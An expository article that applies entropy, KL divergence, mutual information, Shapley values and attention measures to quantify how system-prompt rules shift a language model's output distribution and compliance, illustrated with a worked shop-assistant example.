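# Information-theoretic measures of how much a system prompt's rules change a language model's output distribution

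## System prompts, output distributions and the quantities that compare them

A system prompt is the text that a developer gives a language model before each conversation starts. An online shop might use one to tell its customer-service assistant to discuss only the shop's products, reply only in English and never promise a refund. Users usually do not see this text, but every reply they get depends on it. Developers usually test whether the model follows the instructions by sampling replies and marking each one as a pass or a fail.

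A language model assigns a probability to every reply it could give, and adding a rule to the system prompt can change those probabilities. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and statistical dependence, provides several quantities that measure the size of that change in bits or nats, the usual units of information. These quantities can detect changes even when the most likely answer stays the same. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, give the example of a context that lowers the probability of an answer from 95% to 51%. That answer is still the most likely one, so a test that checks only the most likely answer would miss the change. If that answer were the one that obeys a rule, a developer who samples replies would see violations rise from about 5% of replies to 49%.

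Researchers have mostly applied these quantities to other kinds of context, such as a sentence about a country's capital placed before a geography question. The same definitions apply to system prompts, because a model also receives a system prompt as text before the query.

### System prompts and rules

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a rough consensus that a system prompt's instructions apply throughout the conversation and override conflicting instructions in other messages. The model learns this precedence in training rather than having it programmed in, so it can make mistakes and users can manipulate the model.

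A system prompt is the standing text a developer places at the start of a conversation, though companies name it differently. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), "system" messages come from OpenAI itself, while application developers write "developer" messages, which rank below OpenAI's and above the user's. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to these roles. Anthropic's interface doesn't make this distinction. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, the developer's instructions normally go in a "system" field before all the messages and take precedence over the user's, though developers can also insert system messages later in the conversation.

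*Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts found in program code, reports that 64% of them consist of two messages, and that 96% of those pair a system message with a user message. Developers seem to treat the system message as fixed configuration and the user message as the input that changes. This separation is convenient for measurement because one can hold the user message constant and change only the system prompt.

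Much of a system prompt is background or tone. For measuring obedience, a rule is an instruction that someone can check an output against. Mu and colleagues call such instructions guardrails, a term that covers "respond only in English" but not a general request to be humorous. They found an average of 5.1 guardrails per prompt in collections from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. When they put 1 to 20 if-then rules in a game's system prompt, pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules grew, even without hostile or conflicting input. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and other models of that generation, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

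### From messages to a distribution over responses

A chat model receives the system prompt and the other messages as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software joins the messages and adds special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. According to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, all language models of this type "continue a sequence of tokens", whether or not they were trained for chat.

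Given the sequence so far, the model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, and raising it makes the choice of token more varied. The software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. It repeats this until it draws a special end-of-sequence symbol, as *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) describes.

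The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities at each step. Write $s$ for the system prompt, $q$ for the user's message (the query) and $y = y_1 \ldots y_N$ for a response of $N$ tokens. In the form that Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use, with the prompt written out:

$$p(y \mid s,q) = p(\text{end} \mid s,q,y)\prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid s,q,y_1 \ldots y_{n-1})$$

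If a two-token reply has next-token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, and the model then stops with probability 0.9, the whole reply has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. Each of these probabilities depends on the system prompt, so small effects compound. A rule that raises the probability of each of 200 steps by a relative 1% makes the whole reply about 7.3 times as probable.

The output distribution gives the probability of every possible response to a fixed $s$ and $q$. There are infinitely many such responses, and *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) accordingly defines a language model as a distribution over a countably infinite set of strings. The course notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) point out that most papers write down the product above without checking that it gives a proper distribution, or over what set.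 For instance, a model might leave some probability on never stopping. In practice users impose a maximum length, which ensures that every response ends but also changes the distribution slightly. Temperature changes it too. When a reply depends on a choice between two tokens, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.5 raises a probability of 0.9 to 0.99 but leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. Measurements are comparable only if the maximum length and temperature stay the same.

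In an invented example, a user writes to the shop's assistant in French, and the rule being measured is "reply only in English". Each possible response counts as either English or other. The English responses have a total probability of 0.5 without the rule and 0.9 with it.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how uncertain a single distribution is:

$$H(Y \mid s,q) = -\sum_y p(y \mid s,q)\,\log p(y \mid s,q)$$

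Entropy is the average surprise of a response, where a response with probability $p$ has surprise $-\log p$. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural (one bit is 0.693 nats). Without the rule, the language of the reply is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, so its entropy is 1 bit. With the rule, the entropy falls to 0.469 bits.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions. One of them belongs to the system prompt under study, and the other to a reference condition $s_0$, for example the same prompt with the rule deleted:

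$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y p(y \mid s,q)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid s,q)}{p(y \mid s_0,q)}$$

The ratio gives how many times more probable the rule makes each response. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over responses drawn with the rule in place. According to Amini and colleagues, comparing a model's distribution before and after adding a prompt is an established use of KL divergence.

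With only two classes the sum has two terms. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) uses this form to compare the probability of a feminine pronoun in some context with its probability in an empty one. For the English rule it gives:

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats} = 0.531 \text{ bits}$$

This figure measures only the change in language. If the rule also makes the English replies shorter or more formal, the divergence over complete responses is larger, because grouping responses by language ignores differences within each language. Grouping responses into classes never increases the divergence.

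The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that it is also asymmetric and has no upper limit. Exchanging the two conditions in the same example gives 0.511 nats instead of 0.368, and the divergence becomes infinite if the prompt makes possible a response that had probability zero in the reference condition. A reported KL value therefore means little unless the reader knows which distribution came first and what the reference was. The reference needs some thought because deleting a rule changes the prompt's wording and length as well as its content. For prompt edits in general, Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the effect with that of a harmless paraphrase.

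The advantage of KL divergence is that it detects every shift in probability. The fall from 95% to 51% amounts to at least 0.80 nats, more than twice the effect of the English rule. Yang and colleagues give a smaller example, a fall from 95% to 85%. This has a divergence of about 0.07 nats, but the rate of changed answers cannot detect it because the preferred answer stays the same.

### Pointwise, plain and conditional mutual information

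KL divergence compares one prompt with one reference. Mutual information applies when the prompt varies, and it measures how strongly the output depends on which prompt the model received. If the shop tosses a fair coin for each request and includes the rule only on heads, the French-speaking user gets an English reply with probability 0.7 overall. We write $\bar p(y \mid q)$ for the output distribution averaged over the coin toss.

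Pointwise mutual information concerns a single prompt and a single response:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(s;y \mid q) = \log\frac{p(y \mid s,q)}{\bar p(y \mid q)}$$

Pointwise mutual information is positive when the prompt makes the response more probable than its average across prompts, and negative when the prompt makes it less probable. Mutual information is the average of these values over all pairs of prompt and response, weighted by how often each pair occurs. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) also describes mutual information as this average.

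$$I(S;Y \mid Q=q) = \sum_s p(s)\sum_y p(y \mid s,q)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid s,q)}{\bar p(y \mid q)}$$

| Rule | Reply | Probability of the pair | Pointwise value (bits) | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | English | 0.45 | 0.363 | 0.163 |
| Included | Other | 0.05 | −1.585 | −0.079 |
| Left out | English | 0.25 | −0.485 | −0.121 |
| Left out | Other | 0.25 | 0.737 | 0.184 |

The contributions add up to 0.147 bits. The maximum for this coin is 1 bit, reached only if the model always replied in English with the rule and never without it. On average, the language of one reply therefore provides about a seventh of the information needed to determine whether the rule was present.

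The mutual information is much smaller than the KL divergence of 0.531 bits because it compares each condition with the average of 0.7, while the KL divergence compares 0.9 with 0.5, which is further away. The divergences from the average are 0.168 bits with the rule and 0.126 bits without it, and their mean, 0.147 bits, is the mutual information. This mean is also the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative to KL that Yang and colleagues use. Mutual information also depends on how often the shop includes the rule. If the shop included it in 99 requests out of 100 instead of flipping a coin, the mutual information would drop to 0.007 bits, even though the rule would change the model's output just as much as before.

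Mutual information also equals the uncertainty (entropy) about the reply when the prompt is unknown, minus the average uncertainty that remains once the prompt is known. In the shop example, that is 0.881 − 0.734 = 0.147 bits. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines mutual information between user queries and responses this way, but takes the first entropy from text that the model generates with no input, which can give a different result. In the shop example, using the distribution without the rule instead of the average distribution would make the first entropy 1 bit and the result 0.266 bits. In other cases the result could be negative, which true mutual information never is.

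All of this holds for one French message. Other users write other things, and a rule may matter a great deal for some queries and not at all for others. Conditional mutual information given the query averages over them:

$$I(S;Y \mid Q) = \sum_q p(q)\, I(S;Y \mid Q=q)$$

Suppose nine users in ten write in English and get an English reply with or without the rule, while the tenth writes the French message. The conditional mutual information is then 0.1 × 0.147, or about 0.015 bits. Plain mutual information, $I(S;Y)$, pools the replies to all queries before comparing them. It is lower, at 0.011 bits, because pooling mixes variation due to the rule with variation due to what users asked. If the choice of system prompt does not depend on the query, plain mutual information cannot exceed conditional mutual information.

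Cukier (2026), in *A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models*, shows that the conditional mutual information between the phrases before and after a query lies between zero and the smaller of the two phrases' entropies given the query. For system prompts, this means the value cannot be high if either the prompt or the reply is nearly constant. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, use a KL divergence to measure how much a single context sways a model's answers (the "persuasion score") and mutual information to measure how much contexts sway its answers to a fixed query ("susceptibility").

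Yang and colleagues compute a different mutual information, between a model's answers to the original and altered versions of many prompts. A high value there means that the answers agree and the alteration mattered little. This is nearly the opposite of what a high mutual information between prompt and output means, which is that the output depends strongly on the prompt.

### Influence, certainty and compliance

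People who ask whether a system prompt "works" may be asking about its influence, the certainty of the output, or compliance. Influence is how far the prompt changes the output distribution, which KL divergence and mutual information measure. Entropy measures how certain the output is and needs no reference condition. Compliance is whether or how often outputs obey the rule, and measuring it requires someone to decide which outputs count as obedient.

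The English rule shows that compliance, entropy and influence measure different things. With the rule in place, compliance is 90% and the entropy is 0.469 bits, whatever the model did before. The influence depends on how often the model replied in English without the rule. If it did so 50% of the time, the influence is 0.531 bits. If it did so only 10% of the time, the influence would be 2.54 bits, even though the entropy would be the same before and after. If it already did so 90% of the time, the influence would be zero. A rule that backfired, lowering English replies from 50% to 10%, would also have an influence of 0.531 bits, because KL divergence measures the size of a shift but not its direction.

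## What the definitions imply about rule-following

KL divergence measures the size of a change but not whether it increases compliance, so the English rule scores the same 0.368 nats whether it works or backfires. Reports of a rule's influence therefore also need to include compliance with and without the rule.

### Influence and compliance can come apart

A rule with a low score can still have a large practical benefit. Suppose the shop's assistant already avoids promising refunds in 99% of replies, and a new rule raises this to 99.5%. The divergence between those two rates is about 0.0015 nats, the same as for a rule that raises compliance from 50% to 52.8%. But the refund rule halves the number of violations, preventing 5,000 unwanted promises per million replies.

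A large score can also come from changes that have nothing to do with obedience. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, uses an exact split of KL divergence that separates the two. Write $c$ for compliance with the rule in the prompt, $c_0$ for compliance in the reference condition, and $\mathrm{kl}(c\,\|\,c_0)$ for the divergence between those two yes-or-no distributions. Then

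$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathrm{kl}(c\,\|\,c_0) + c\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{obey}} + (1-c)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{break}}$$

$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{obey}}$ compares the obedient replies across the two conditions, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{break}}$ does the same for the disobedient ones. Suppose a badly worded English rule leaves English replies at 50% but raises the share of those replies that open with an apology from 1% to 99%. The compliance term is zero, but the apologies alone contribute 2.25 nats, about six times the influence of the English rule that worked.

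Mutual information can also be high when compliance is zero. For example, the shop might pick one of four languages at random for each conversation and use the system prompt to tell the model to reply in that language. A model that always replies in the next language on the list never complies. But the required language can be worked out exactly from the reply, so the mutual information is at its maximum of ln 4, or 1.386 nats.

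The inference does work in the other direction. Fano's inequality, a standard result linking errors to information, sets a minimum on mutual information when violations are rare. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) states it for a value drawn uniformly from $M$ candidates, with error rate $\varepsilon$ and $h$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome:

$$I \ge \ln M - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \ln(M-1)$$

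With four languages and a 10% violation rate, the mutual information must be at least 0.951 nats. The paper summarizes the bound as "high error implies low used information", which is too strong in general. Its analysis includes a slack term that is zero only when all wrong answers are equally likely. The next-language model doesn't meet this condition because it always gives the same wrong answer to a given instruction.

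Zero mutual information is also ambiguous, because Cukier distinguishes two ways it can arise between the phrases before and after a query. The phrases may vary independently, as when "he", "she" or "they" comes before "looked" and "up" or "down" comes after it. Or the query may fix the phrase that follows, as "carpe" fixes "diem". In the shop example, the first case is a model that mixes languages regardless of the prompt, and the second is one that always replies in English. Neither model's replies depend on the prompt, but the second model always follows a rule to reply in English. The entropy of the replies distinguishes the two cases, since it is zero only when the reply is fixed. Cukier's analysis is mathematical and includes no experiments on a model.

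### How far compliance can move

KL divergence does give one guarantee about compliance, and the proof takes two steps. Sorting replies into obedient and disobedient can only lower the divergence or leave it unchanged, which is a case of the data-processing inequality. Pinsker's inequality then says that the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions is at least twice the squared difference between their rates. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) proves both steps for language-model outputs. Together they give

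$$|c - c_0| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

with KL in nats. A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore allows compliance to change by at most 10 percentage points in either direction. For the English rule the limit is 43 points and the actual change is 40, so the bound is sometimes close to the truth.

A small divergence per token can allow a large change in compliance over a long reply. The divergence of a whole reply is the expected sum of its token-by-token divergences, so 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens comes to 10 nats, which is enough for compliance to fall from 99.99% to zero. Pinsker's inequality stops limiting the change in compliance once the divergence reaches 2 nats, which happens after 40 tokens at this rate.

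For rules that the model nearly always obeys, the divergence between the two compliance rates gives a tighter limit than Pinsker's inequality. If compliance is 99% in the reference condition, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows it to fall only to about 96.4%, compared with 89% under Pinsker's inequality. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) similarly notes that confidence bounds can be tighter without Pinsker's simplification.

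Averaging over queries can hide a serious failure. An average of 0.02 nats over 100 queries might consist of 2 nats on one query and zero on the other 99. Average compliance can change by at most 10 percentage points, but compliance on the affected query could fall from 86% to zero. *Shape it Up!* (2025), a paper on keeping models safe during fine-tuning, derives an average guarantee of this kind, but it compares a fine-tuned model with a reference model, not two prompts. It limits the rise in harmful responses to $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, twice the tightest limit. Such a guarantee covers only the queries in the average. *ThinkSafe* similarly notes that its analysis does not establish that safe behaviour carries over to a different distribution of prompts.

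*Adversarial Self-Distillation* points out that a small divergence between grouped outputs does not guarantee a small divergence between the full distributions. A low score for the language of the reply limits how often the model can break the English rule, but not how often it can promise refunds. A score based on the first token alone doesn't limit refund promises either, since a promise can come later in the reply.

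The bound can also be used in reverse, to infer a rule's minimum influence from a behavioural test. If compliance changes by 40 percentage points, the divergence must be at least 0.32 nats. *ProvenAI* (2026), which traces the evidence behind generated answers, proves a similar result for a model that always picks its most probable token. If the model gives its chosen token at least 90% probability and removing a piece of context changes the answer, the divergence at the first token that differs is also at least 0.32 nats. But the chosen token can stay the same even when the distribution changes, as in the paper's example with a divergence of 0.092 nats, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that a rule has no influence.

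### What the reference condition changes

A researcher can measure a prompt's influence against an empty prompt or against the average output over a pool of prompts. The two choices answer different questions, and a short derivation shows how they relate. For a fixed query, write $p_s$ for the output distribution under prompt $s$, $\bar p$ for its average over the pool and $r$ for the distribution under the empty prompt. For every response,

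$$\log\frac{p_s}{r} = \log\frac{p_s}{\bar p} + \log\frac{\bar p}{r}$$

Averaging both sides over responses and then over prompts gives

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_s\,\|\,r) = I(S;Y \mid Q=q) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,r)$$

The average divergence from the empty-prompt distribution equals the mutual information plus the divergence of the average prompted distribution from the empty-prompt distribution. The mutual information measures how much the prompts' effects differ from each other, and the second term measures what those effects have in common.

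Take two equally likely prompts and an empty prompt that gives English replies half the time:

| English replies under the two prompts | Average divergence from the empty prompt (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Divergence of the average from the empty prompt (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |

When both prompts work equally well, the mutual information is zero even though each raises the share of replies in English by 40 percentage points. A developer who compared drafts of a system prompt by mutual information would miss the effect of every rule the drafts share.

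The persuasion score of Du and colleagues uses the average over contexts as its reference, so a context's score depends on the other contexts in the pool. In the example, a prompt that produces 90% English replies scores zero when pooled with an equally effective prompt and 0.368 nats when pooled with the one that backfires. This reference makes sense for Du and colleagues' purpose, which was to measure how much a model's answers depend on context. The natural reference for measuring the effect of one rule is the same prompt with that rule deleted.

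### Crediting one rule among several

A rule's removal score is the divergence between the model's output distributions with and without that rule. The score works well for a rule that acts alone, but system prompts often contain rules that overlap, depend on each other or conflict. The table shows three invented pairs of rules, where 50% of replies are in English when neither rule is present. It also gives each rule's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what the rule adds over every order in which the rules could be added. Here, the value of a set of rules is the divergence between the output distribution with that set and the one with neither rule.

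| Pair | English with rule A only | English with rule B only | English with both | Removal score of each rule (nats) | Shapley value of each rule (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.184 |
| Complementary | 50% | 50% | 90% | 0.368 | 0.184 |
| Opposed | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.511 | 0 |

The rules "reply only in English" and "never use another language" are redundant. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero, and a developer who trusted those scores and deleted both would lose the whole effect. The rules "follow the house style" and "the house style is English" are complementary. Removing either one eliminates the entire effect, so each rule's removal score equals that effect, and adding the two scores counts it twice.

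Researchers have found both errors in related settings. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) tested removal scores on agents' "skills" (sets of written instructions for a task). In synthetic skills with known interactions, removal gave redundant pairs zero credit and counted complementary pairs twice. In real skills, the removal scores often added up to a total that had the wrong sign or was several times larger than the actual benefit. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that redundant agents also received zero credit. Both papers score contributions to a task rather than divergence, but removal scores are calculated the same way for either.

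*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example in which one instruction seems to have had a measurable effect only after another was deleted. The prompt contained a work-rate puzzle, an instruction to convert the answer's units and an instruction to report a smaller number than the one calculated. Deleting the "smaller number" instruction changed none of five sampled answers. Deleting the unit conversion changed all five, and one of the new answers was 30 instead of 60, apparently because the model now followed the "smaller number" instruction. Five samples are weak evidence that this instruction had no effect in the full prompt, since even a true change rate of 45% would produce no changes in five samples about one time in twenty.

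*The Paradox of Robustness*, a 2026 study, tested whether emotional personal stories sway models that should decide cases by fixed rules. To try to avoid redundancy, the researchers removed both an explicit instruction to ignore the stories and similar clauses in the rules themselves. They crossed this removal with a change in where the story appeared, and collected 10,473 valid responses from eight models. Removing the clauses shifted outcomes by 0.9%, and the interaction with placement was 0.8%. As with the refund rule that the assistant already obeyed, the clauses had little to change because the models mostly ignored the stories anyway.

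Conditional mutual information can credit a rule while averaging over whether other rules are present. Suppose the shop tosses a separate coin for each of two rules. For a fixed query, the chain rule of information then divides their joint effect:

$$I(A,B;Y) = I(A;Y) + I(B;Y \mid A)$$

For the redundant pair this gives 0.083 = 0.032 + 0.051 nats, and for the complementary pair 0.072 = 0.021 + 0.051 nats. The credit each rule gets depends on the order, because whichever rule comes second gets the larger share. Rule B's conditional value is 0.051 nats in both pairs, so it does not show whether the rules duplicate or depend on each other. That value is an average over the cases where A is absent and where A is present, and looking at each case separately does distinguish the pairs. In the redundant pair, B carries 0.102 nats when A is absent and nothing when A is present, and in the complementary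 pair these values are reversed.

Shapley values don't depend on order, and they always add up to the total effect. *SkillShapley* (2026) gives some evidence that they identify the parts that matter. On three agent tasks, performance fell faster when instruction blocks were removed in order of Shapley value, highest first, than when they were removed according to simpler rankings, including one based on single removals. But in the table, redundant and complementary rules have identical Shapley values. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that two identical models likewise each get half the credit, although either could replace the other. Pairwise interaction values can distinguish redundant rules from complementary ones. In the example, the interaction is −0.368 nats for the redundant pair and +0.368 for the complementary pair. *Adaptive Prompting* (2025)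 uses these values to find redundancies and synergies among prompting techniques.

Even with averaging, the two strong rules in the opposed pair both get a Shapley value of zero, because they cancel each other and KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. If the researcher calculates Shapley values from compliance instead, rule A gets +40 percentage points and rule B gets −40, which correctly describes their opposite effects.

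Another obstacle is that an exact Shapley calculation needs every combination of rules, which means 32 prompts for five rules and over a million for twenty. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to language-model agents. It found 183 violations of diminishing returns, cases in which a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Adding whichever component helps most at each step is therefore unreliable for those agents, and developers who build system prompts one rule at a time may have the same problem.

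### Pricing a prompt's help, including reasoning time

*The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) measures how much easier a prompt makes it for a model to produce a particular output, such as a proof or a program. For a model that answers without reasoning first, the value of prompt $p$ for output $z$ is $\log_2 [P(z \mid p)/P(z)]$. This has the form of pointwise mutual information, with the unprompted distribution as the reference. Unlike KL divergence, the value can be negative. For example, a prompt that cuts an output's probability from 0.4 to 0.1 has a value of −2 bits. Averaging the value over outputs sampled with the prompt gives the KL divergence of the prompted distribution from the unprompted one.

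Pass derives the measure from algorithmic information theory, where the complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. The algorithmic mutual information between a hint and the string is the number of bits by which the hint shortens that program. No algorithm can compute this length in general. Pass makes it computable by replacing the general-purpose computer with the language model, so that a "program" is the string of random bits that determines which tokens the model draws. The length of the shortest such program is always within two bits of $-\log_2 P(z)$.

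Many current models reason before they answer, and a hint may save reasoning without changing the final probability. Pass therefore adds a charge for reasoning, in the style of a 1973 definition by Leonid Levin. For one sampled chain of reasoning $H$ in context $y$, the difficulty of producing $z$ is

$$\min_t \left\{ -\log_2 P(z \mid y, H_{\le t}) + \log_2 \kappa(t) \right\}$$

where $H_{\le t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of reasoning and $\kappa(t)$ is the cost of using them. Pass takes the median over many chains, so that a rare lucky thought doesn't dominate, and subtracts the difficulty with the prompt from the difficulty without it. A value of $b$ bits means that reproducing the output without the prompt typically costs $2^b$ times as much. If a hint cuts the cost from 8,000 units to 1,000 at the same final probability, its value is 3 bits, although a comparison of final probabilities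 would give zero.

A small demonstration shows that letting a model reason before answering can change whether a hint counts as helpful. Pass gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model the first step of the reference solution to each of twelve school mathematics problems, and sampled 64 chains of reasoning per problem with and without it. In six problems, the step had positive value at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles, yet in five of those six it made the correct answer less likely if the model had to answer at once. In the other six, the step's effect was harmful, negligible or mixed. Pass presents this as an illustration, and the results depend on the cost function. Several of the positive values shrank almost to zero when the function gave reasoning tokens less weight. Pass also inserted the step directly into the model's reasoning, because placing it in the user's message had much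 less effect in a preliminary comparison.

For system-prompt rules, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as the output. Pass assumes that someone specifies it in advance, and warns that a prompt can get a high value by supplying random text for the model to repeat. A rule that tells the assistant to end with a certain 20-digit number could score about 66 bits for the exact reply, whatever the reply says about refunds. To avoid this, Pass scores a verifier's verdict instead of the exact text. The value then compares how much reasoning the model needs before its work first passes. This suits a task like finding a valid proof but not a prohibition, because a model already complies with a rule against promising refunds before it writes anything. Such a rule would have almost no value by this definition, even if it prevented thousands of promises.

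### Limits on what a prompt can convey

Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, ask what a model cannot do when its prompt carries too little information. In their setup, a user has a task in mind and writes a prompt, the system turns the prompt into an internal representation, and a solver answers using only that representation. They measure error by the KL divergence from the user's ideal output distribution to the model's actual one. Unlike influence, this measure compares the output with a target that someone has already specified, so it distinguishes obeying a rule from disobeying it. If the ideal is to always obey, 90% compliance means an error of at least 0.105 nats, and 10% compliance means at least 2.30 nats.

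Their main theorem considers $K$ equally likely tasks that together make up a share $\alpha$ of all tasks. It assumes that no single output distribution suits two of them, in the sense that its average divergence from any two ideals is at least $\delta$. It also assumes that the internal representation contains at most $B$ nats of information about the task. The average error is then at least

$$\alpha\delta\left[1 - \frac{B + \ln 2}{\ln K}\right]$$

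whenever the bracket is positive. The proof runs through Fano's inequality. A given representation can produce an error below $\delta$ for at most one task, so each representation amounts to a guess about which task the user meant. With too little information many of those guesses must be wrong, and each wrong guess costs at least $\delta$. For 1,000 tasks and 2 nats of information, the minimum is 61% of $\alpha\delta$, and neither more data nor a larger model removes it as long as $B$ stays the same. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) derives a related limit for questions that a model must answer in one pass.

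How much this matters for system prompts depends on $B$. Identifying one of 1,000 tasks takes about 10 bits, which a three-digit number can supply, so a written prompt can usually carry enough information. The limit is more relevant when the developer describes a rule vaguely or the model loses the distinction while processing the text. The theorem takes $B$ as given and gives no way to measure it in a real model. It also concerns average error over a family of tasks, so it cannot predict whether a model will break a particular rule.

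Mguni and colleagues prove a separate limit for systems restricted to certain outputs, for instance by safety constraints. If the user's ideal distribution is at least $\varepsilon$ nats from every permitted distribution in a fraction $\beta$ of cases, the average error is at least $\beta\varepsilon$. Suppose a clinician's ideal model would assign a 90% probability to "urgent" for certain patients, but a safety policy caps that probability at 60%. The error for those patients is at least 0.226 nats, even if the model understands the request perfectly. Likewise, a developer's rule that asks for something outside the permitted outputs will fail however clearly the developer words it.

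Information about the task is therefore necessary for good performance across many tasks, but it is not sufficient. For good performance, Mguni and colleagues require that the prompt identify the task, that this information survive processing, and that the system's aims match the user's. They also require that some prompt can produce the desired behaviour. The model that always answers in the next language on the list meets all the information requirements but never gives the reply the developer wanted.

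## Measures taken inside the model: attention entropy and changed representations

The limits that Mguni and colleagues derive depend on how much of a prompt's information survives processing inside the model. Some researchers measure this processing directly. They examine either attention, which carries information from the prompt into the processing of later text, or the model's internal representations of that text. These measures are not divergences between output distributions, so researchers need separate evidence that the measures track what the model writes.

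### Attention entropy and pointer fidelity

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Units called attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. A head gives each position, up to and including the current one, a relevance score. It converts these scores into weights that add up to 1, just as the model converts token scores into probabilities at temperature 1. The head then takes a vector from each position, multiplies it by that position's weight and adds up the results.

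*Rule Encoding and Compliance in Large Language Models* (Diederich, 2025) uses attention weights to analyse how the format of rules in a system prompt affects compliance. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. One of its measures is attention entropy, $H_{\text{att}}$, the entropy of a head's weights, which describes how widely the head spreads its attention.

With 100 positions, attention entropy ranges from 0, when one position gets all the weight, to ln 100, or 4.61 nats, when every position gets the same weight. It is separate from output entropy, so a head can give all its weight to one token while the model still assigns similar probabilities to English and French.

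The other measure, pointer fidelity, is the average attention weight that falls on the tokens of the relevant rule. If a head in the shop's assistant gives 30% of its weight to the words "reply only in English" at every position where that rule matters, its pointer fidelity is 0.3. Someone has to decide which rule matters at which position. This is fairly easy for a rule about the first word of a reply, but harder for "never promise a refund", which applies at every position and usually has no visible effect on the reply. Neither measure uses a reference condition, so they can't show what a rule changed.

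### Anchor tokens and the three propositions

Diederich's argument centres on anchors, tokens that recur in every rule of a structured format. Examples are "if", "then" and the ":-" that separates a conclusion from its conditions in logic programming. Diederich claims that anchors resemble each other inside the model and stand out from ordinary text, and that a structured format therefore concentrates attention on the rules.

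According to Proposition 1, attention entropy falls when the number of anchors stays fixed and the average gap between their scores and those of other tokens widens. This is correct if all anchors share one score and all other tokens share a lower one. But it can fail when scores vary within a group, because the proposition constrains only the averages. Suppose that 10 of 100 positions are anchors with a relative weight of 2, 89 are ordinary tokens with a weight of 1, and one other token has a weight of 10,000. That token takes nearly all the attention, and the entropy is 0.11 nats. Raising each anchor's weight to 1,000 widens the gap but divides most of the attention between that token and the ten anchors, so the entropy rises to 1.88 nats. Such tokens occur in trained models, which often concentrate attention on the first token of the text, an effect known as an attention sink (Xiang, 2026,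 *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*).

According to a corollary, predictable wording in the parts of a rule that carry no meaning leaves more attention for the parts that do. Attention weights add up to 1, so less weight on some tokens means more on others, but the paper doesn't derive a link between how predictable a token is and how much weight it receives.

Proposition 2 says that adding similar anchors raises both pointer fidelity and attention entropy, so that redundancy has a cost. The argument relies on the limit in which anchors take all the weight, where $m$ equal anchors give an entropy of $\ln m$. Away from that limit the result depends on how many anchors there already are. The table shows 100 positions where each anchor has 100 times the weight of any other token:

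| Anchors | Share of attention on anchors | Attention entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.98 |
| 4 | 81% | 2.49 |
| 10 | 92% | 2.77 |
| 100 | 100% | 4.61 |

The first few anchors lower the entropy because they take weight from the many ordinary tokens. The trade-off begins only after about four anchors, and ten anchors still give a lower entropy than one. Diederich's approximate formula leaves out the uncertainty about whether the weight falls on an anchor, which is 0.69 nats in the one-anchor case.

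Attention to anchors can also be high when little of it goes to the relevant rule. If 20 rules each contain an identical "if", a head that splits all its attention equally among those tokens gives the relevant rule only 5%. Structured formatting helps the model find the rules as a group, but something else must pick out the one that applies.

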